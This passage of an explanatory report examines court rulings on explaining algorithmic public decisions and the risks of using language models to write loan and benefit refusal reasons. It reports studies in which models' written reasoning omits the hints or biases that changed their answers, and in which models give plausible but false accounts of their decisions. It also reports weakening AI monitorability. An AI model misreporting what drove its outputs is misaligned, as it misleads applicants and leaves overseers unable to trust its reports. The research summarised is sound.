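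In the appeals process, a manager could raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined the phrase, and people who lost at this stage did not learn why. At a hearing, they could not submit as evidence the booklet that assessors used to score their abilities, because its publisher wanted to keep it confidential. A difference of a few points in that score could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

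Winmill held that both the tool and the appeals process violated due process. He ordered the state to define its standard, explain its denials, let people present the disputed scoring at hearings, and improve and regularly test the tool. He also ordered it to make a plan for providing every recipient with a competent person to help with an appeal. Almost 39 per cent had no legal guardian or conservator, and one service coordinator said most of her clients could not read the notice. In October 2016, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho gave preliminary approval to a settlement but withheld final approval of the revised budget notice.

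#### Rulings in Italy and Spain

European courts have gone further in asking agencies to connect an algorithm to the law. In April 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled on an algorithm that the education ministry had used to assign teachers to posts. Some teachers were sent to distant provinces and could not find out why. The court accepted that agencies may automate such decisions but held that people must be able to learn how the algorithm works. It also held that the ministry must translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, in terms that citizens and judges can understand. In another case that December, it held that companies supplying software for public decisions cannot use confidentiality to avoid explaining how the software works.

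That requires part of a justification as well as an explanation. Górski reports that two other courts, an appeals court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court, asked for less. They required companies to disclose only the overall weights of their factors, not how those factors counted in an individual's case. Both courts ruled before the EU Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

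The Spanish Supreme Court's September 2025 judgment on BOSCO is probably the most important recent ruling on secrecy in public systems. BOSCO is a government program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a transparency group, had concluded that the program was rejecting eligible applicants, and asked for the source code. The government and the lower courts refused, citing intellectual property and security, but the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access to it.

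The Spanish judgment helps outsiders look for errors without waiting for a refused applicant to sue. This works well for BOSCO because the program applies fixed legal conditions, so a programmer and a lawyer can compare its code with the regulation. They could not compare a neural network's weights with the regulation in this way. A pensioner who is refused the discount still needs a letter giving the condition she failed and the income the program used.

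## Using language models to decide or to write the reasons

An agency with thousands of refusal letters to send may want to write them with a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Banks already let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). A language model can play three roles in explaining a decision, and its role determines what the letter must accurately describe.

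| What the language model does | What the reasons must be true of | How they can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords reasons that software has selected from another model | The other model and the applicant's file | The wording adds, drops or reverses a reason |
| Drafts reasons for a person's decision | What that person relied on | The draft makes a good argument that the person never considered |
| Recommends the decision and explains itself | How the language model got from the file to the recommendation | The explanation leaves out something that changed the recommendation |

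An applicant could not tell these apart, because all three produce a fluent letter.

### Rewording reasons from another model

Rewording is the easiest of the three to check, because the right reasons exist before the language model writes anything. A lender could work in four steps:

1. Its software selects the reasons and records each factor, the applicant's value and the direction in which it counted.
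2. A language model receives only this record and turns it into plain sentences.
3. A second language model, which does not see the record, lists every factor in the letter with its value and direction.
4. Ordinary code compares the list with the record. If they differ, the letter goes back for revision, and after a few failures the lender sends a fixed template.

Suppose the lender compares the car-loan applicant with people who narrowly passed, so the permitted reasons are her card utilisation (85 per cent) and her five credit applications in six months.

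| | Letter | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | We refused your application mainly because you are using 85 per cent of your card limits. You have also applied for credit five times in the past six months. | Both reasons match the record. |
| Faulty | We refused your application because you have applied for credit six times in the past five months. Your oldest account is also only two years old, which suggests that you have little experience of managing debt. | Utilisation is missing, the figures for applications are wrong, and length of history is an addition. |

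Her oldest account is two years old, so an employee who compared the faulty letter with her file might approve that sentence. The remark about managing debt is harder to catch, since a check limited to factors, values and directions would miss it. The second model should also list any claim that doesn't match something in the record. If the lender wants to explain why a factor matters, it can add an approved sentence to the record.

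#### Why the software should select the reasons

A lender or agency could skip the first step and ask the language model to find the reasons itself. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* tested this with 20 language models and seven sets of rules, including those for US food assistance, student aid and public housing. The models received the rules, the request and the refusal. Their explanations often gave one true reason and left out others, like the letter to the benefits applicant with three disqualifying problems.

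Many of the test cases had several reasons for refusal. For 37 per cent of the explanations that fully covered at least one reason, the person would still have been refused however she changed the cited facts. The leading commercial models did much better. In 92 to 99 per cent of cases with several reasons, they cited a set of facts that could be changed to reverse the refusal. But most of the stronger models fell below 80 per cent when there were four or more independent reasons. A program that applies fixed rules can list every failed condition without a language model, so an agency has little reason to accept these errors.

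When the study's researcher asked a language model to check whether the stated reasons were correct, it approved nearly every explanation. A strong model could spot the incomplete explanations when asked instead whether acting on them would work.

#### How often the wording goes wrong

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured the errors language models make when they put a model's explanation into words. They trained models on four public datasets about credit, employment and education, then selected 100 people from each dataset whom the models had scored unfavourably. Five language models wrote explanations from each person's profile and the three factors with the largest SHAP values. A separate model extracted the claims from these explanations for comparison with the original inputs. The table shows the share of correct claims.

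| Language model | Values, German credit data | Directions, German credit data | Directions, all four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 71.2% |

Even the best accuracy on directions would be too low to send letters unchecked. If each letter lists three factors, an error rate of 2 per cent means about six wrong directions in every 100 letters.

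Most of the errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods, statements that sound reasonable but contradict the attribution. In 86 per cent of the cases where the text got the direction of a factor's effect wrong, it presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. For example, having no checking account counted in favour of the German credit applicants, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly.

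Such errors were easier to make in the experiment because the researchers chose the three factors with the largest effects, including those that had helped the applicant. A lender can probably avoid most false but plausible reasons by giving the language model only the factors that counted against the applicant and withholding the rest of her profile.

The errors affected some groups more than others. In the employment data, one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini wrote that it counted against them in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the text gave the right direction for the most important factor to 37 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men. The two most accurate models had no such gaps. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the race of applicants refused by a law school, it added a disclaimer to the letters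 of 38 per cent of non-white applicants and 12 per cent of white ones, saying that race and gender had played no role. The disclaimers took up part of a 250-word limit, so those letters explained less. Leaving protected characteristics out of the prompt mostly prevents this, but it does not prevent errors that depend on other facts in the file, so a lender should also compare error rates between groups.

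Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe a single failure in detail. A 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 applied to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and their scoring system put the risk of default at 94 per cent, mainly because of the size of the loan. The generated text omitted the loan size and gave the applicant's age, income and venture as the reasons for the high risk, although all three had lowered the estimate. The language model was very small, and one case cannot show how often this happens. The case is still useful because the error occurred even though the prompt contained the usual precautions, such as supplying only the top factors with their signs. Pratama and Tseng conclude that a lender must check the text after generation and use a template if the text fails the check.

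#### Whether checking and revising works

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a language model that revised explanations until they passed a check or reached a limit. The researchers started with 100 explanations from five datasets, including credit, diabetes and stroke data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the claims, code compared them with the SHAP values, and the same language model rewrote any text with errors. The number of faulty explanations fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. On the diabetes and stroke data, it fell from 12 to 1.

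Giving the model detailed repair instructions left 8 or 9 faulty explanations. Telling it only which factor had which type of error worked better. Asking another model to improve the flow of the text made the order of the factors less accurate on four of the five datasets.

These figures depend on the extraction being right. He and Martens found that the extraction sometimes reported errors in correct explanations, which leads to an unnecessary revision but does little harm. A missed error would be worse, because the lender would send the letter with the error in it. When Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 of their own extractions by hand, 94 were fully correct. A lender should therefore have people read a sample of the letters that pass.

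### Drafting reasons for a person's decision

Suppose a loan officer refuses a self-employed man because his monthly income is irregular, then asks a language model to write the letter explaining why. The model has his file and her decision but not her reason, and it writes that he was refused because his card balances are high. The balances are high, and this is a common reason for refusal, so she signs the letter.

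Every sentence in this letter is true of the file, but the letter gives the wrong reason for the decision, as did the bank's argument that hid its use of a postcode. Comparing the draft with the file would not reveal this, and there is no other record to check it against. The officer could correct the draft, but persuasive text may lead her to accept an argument she had not thought of, much as written explanations made physicians follow a model's advice more closely.

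As with the home-care official, the simplest remedy is for the officer to note her reasons before she sees a draft. A note such as "Income varies too much, bank statements January to June" is enough. The language model then rewords her note, and the lender can run the same checks that it runs on reasons selected by software. If she saw an automated recommendation, the file should record that too.

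A bank can test whether its current drafts are accurate by asking officers to note their reasons in a few hundred cases, generating drafts without those notes, and counting how often the notes and drafts give the same reasons. This takes time that the bank hoped to save, but it needs to be done only on a sample unless the results are poor.

### Letting the language model decide and explain itself

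A lender could also give a language model the whole application, including bank statements and a letter about a gap in employment, and ask for a recommendation with reasons. The reasons would have to accurately describe how the model reached its recommendation.

Nothing in the way a language model works guarantees that the reasons it gives are the ones that led to its recommendation. It generates text piece by piece, calculating each piece from everything before it with billions of numerical parameters. It produces the reasons in the same way as the recommendation, without looking them up in a log of what it did. It has learned from many examples what a sensible credit explanation looks like, so it can write one whatever factors led to the recommendation.

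Newer systems, called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can affect the answer, so they are better evidence of how the model reached it than an explanation written afterwards. But if training rewards a model only for correct answers, it does not directly reward complete or accurate steps.

#### The hint experiments

Researchers have tested written reasoning by deliberately changing a model's answer and checking whether its explanation mentions the cause. In one 2023 test, Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. This influenced the models' answers to new questions, but their explanations did not mention it.

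Later experiments on reasoning models follow four steps:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. If the answer changes to D, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If the reasoning argues for D purely from chemistry, it leaves out what changed the answer.

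In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left the hint out was usually longer, so detail does not show that an account is complete.

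Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights and 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and averaged 69.7. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, far above Anthropic's figure. Young suggests possible reasons for the difference: the hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. Judging the same texts differently raised the average to 82.6 per cent. The experiments therefore do not provide a reliable error rate, though every model failed to acknowledge the hint in some cases.

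How often a hint was acknowledged in the reasoning also depended on its type. The rate was 79 per cent for a hint about illicit access to the answer key, but only 36 per cent for a claim that the model had given the same answer before. A note in a loan file that the lender refused the same person last year might similarly influence a model's decision without being acknowledged in its reasons.

An applicant would normally see only the final answer, which discloses even less than the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint. In 55 per cent of the 10,506 cases where the hint influenced the answer, such words appeared only in the reasoning, and in 12 per cent they appeared in neither. A letter based on the final answer would have omitted the influence about two-thirds of the time. Keyword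 searches are crude, but a lender that uses a reasoning model should at least keep a record of the reasoning.

Asking a model afterwards why it gave an answer is not a dependable way to learn the reason. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a thought into a model's reasoning, such as a concern that pseudoscientists misuse Einstein's name. The model then left Einstein out of its answer. When the researchers asked why, some explanations mentioned the inserted thought, while others invented a different cause.

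#### From exam questions to loan decisions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested seven language models on loan, hiring and university admission decisions, which are closer to real credit decisions than exam questions with planted hints are. It looked for factors that affected the decisions but did not appear in the models' reasoning, and found gender, race, English proficiency, Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing.

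Suppose two people with identical finances each write a letter about a gap in employment, one in formal English and the other in casual English. If the lender refuses only the second, the style of the letter is a principal reason, but the explanation might cite "unstable employment" instead. That applicant would have no reason to suspect the real cause, and the lender might not know it either.

Better models may not solve the problem. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release and tracks how easily people or other systems could catch them doing something undesirable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties this depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which the institute published on 2 December. Such monitoring relies partly on visible reasoning, which is becoming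 less dependable as evidence. The institute is concerned with AI agents that act on their own, not with credit letters, but a lender that plans to rely on written reasoning for its notices can't assume that the next version of a model will show its reasoning as openly as the current one.

### Whether people's reasons are any better

The law firm Debevoise argues in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) that this standard is too demanding. It says a loan officer doesn't know everything that affected her decision either, which may have included her view of the economy or a doubt about the applicant's second job that she could not justify. Companies can still describe the process, the data and the main factors, which is all anyone expects of a human decision. Debevoise thinks most decisions made with generative AI can meet the standard applied to human ones.

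The comparison is partly fair, since no law requires a lender to trace every parameter or every brain cell. Process and data records are also useful because they can show which documents the model received, which version the lender used and whether a person reviewed the result. An applicant could learn from them that the lender read the wrong bank statement. The records would also cover much of the explanation of the system's role that Article 86 of the AI Act requires.

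However, like the ICO's process-based explanations, they do not give the principal reasons that Regulation B requires. Debevoise accepts that credit law requires disclosure of the main factors, and imagines a résumé-scoring tool that can report the two factors that weighed most in its score. But the hint experiments cast doubt on this ability, and the firm writes that a language model's account of its own output is almost certainly inaccurate.

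The reasons people give for their decisions can also be unreliable, so both their reasons and a language model's should be checked. A loan officer's hidden habits affect only the cases she handles, but a model's could affect every applicant if the lender uses it for all of them. The lender can test the model by changing details in an applicant's file and running it again, which it can't do with an officer.

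#### Finding the reasons by rerunning the model

A lender can use such reruns to find reasons without trusting the model's account. Language models can give different answers to the same file, so it has to run each version several times. Suppose it runs an application 20 times in each form and gets these results:

| Version of the file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 19 |
| Longer credit history | 18 |
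| Lower monthly debts | 4 |
| Same letter in more formal English | 9 |

Monthly debts are clearly a reason, and so is the style of the letter. If the model's explanation was "short credit history and high debts", the lender should neither send it nor simply add the letter's style to it. The lender should stop using the system until it has found out why style matters, because the effect could disadvantage people by national origin.

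The test reveals only the effects of factors that someone thinks to vary. A file full of text has no fixed list of factors as a scorecard does, and few lenders would have thought of testing formality. The test also takes a lot of computation. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), which compares the effects that language models ascribe to financial factors with those factors' SHAP values, notes that SHAP requires many runs.

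For ordinary consumer credit, a safer design is to let the language model read documents but not decide. It could extract the monthly income from a bank statement and pass it to a scorecard or constrained model, which would make the decision. Lenders could then derive the reasons from that second model with the methods they already use. The language model may still misread the income, so the letter should state the figure for the applicant to check.

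### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal numbers directly instead of relying on its text. One of their tools is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, such as the model's final answer. Young reports that Boppana and colleagues used probes in 2026 to show that reasoning models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it.

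If a probe showed that a model had decided to refuse a loan before it wrote anything about the applicant's debts, the lender would have good reason to distrust a refusal letter that cited those debts. But the probe would not prove the letter wrong, because the debts might still have caused the early decision.

A probe can't yet supply the reasons that belong in the letter. It can show that the model contains information about the applicant's writing style, but not that the model used it. To show that the model used it, a researcher has to change the numbers inside the model that represent writing style and see whether the recommendation changes. Even then, someone must translate a pattern of numbers into a statement about the applicant that she can check. Changing the application and rerunning the model gives similar evidence in terms she already understands. Internal methods would be most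 useful when nobody knows what to change in the application. They could point to a factor such as formality, which the lender could then test by rerunning the model on an edited application.
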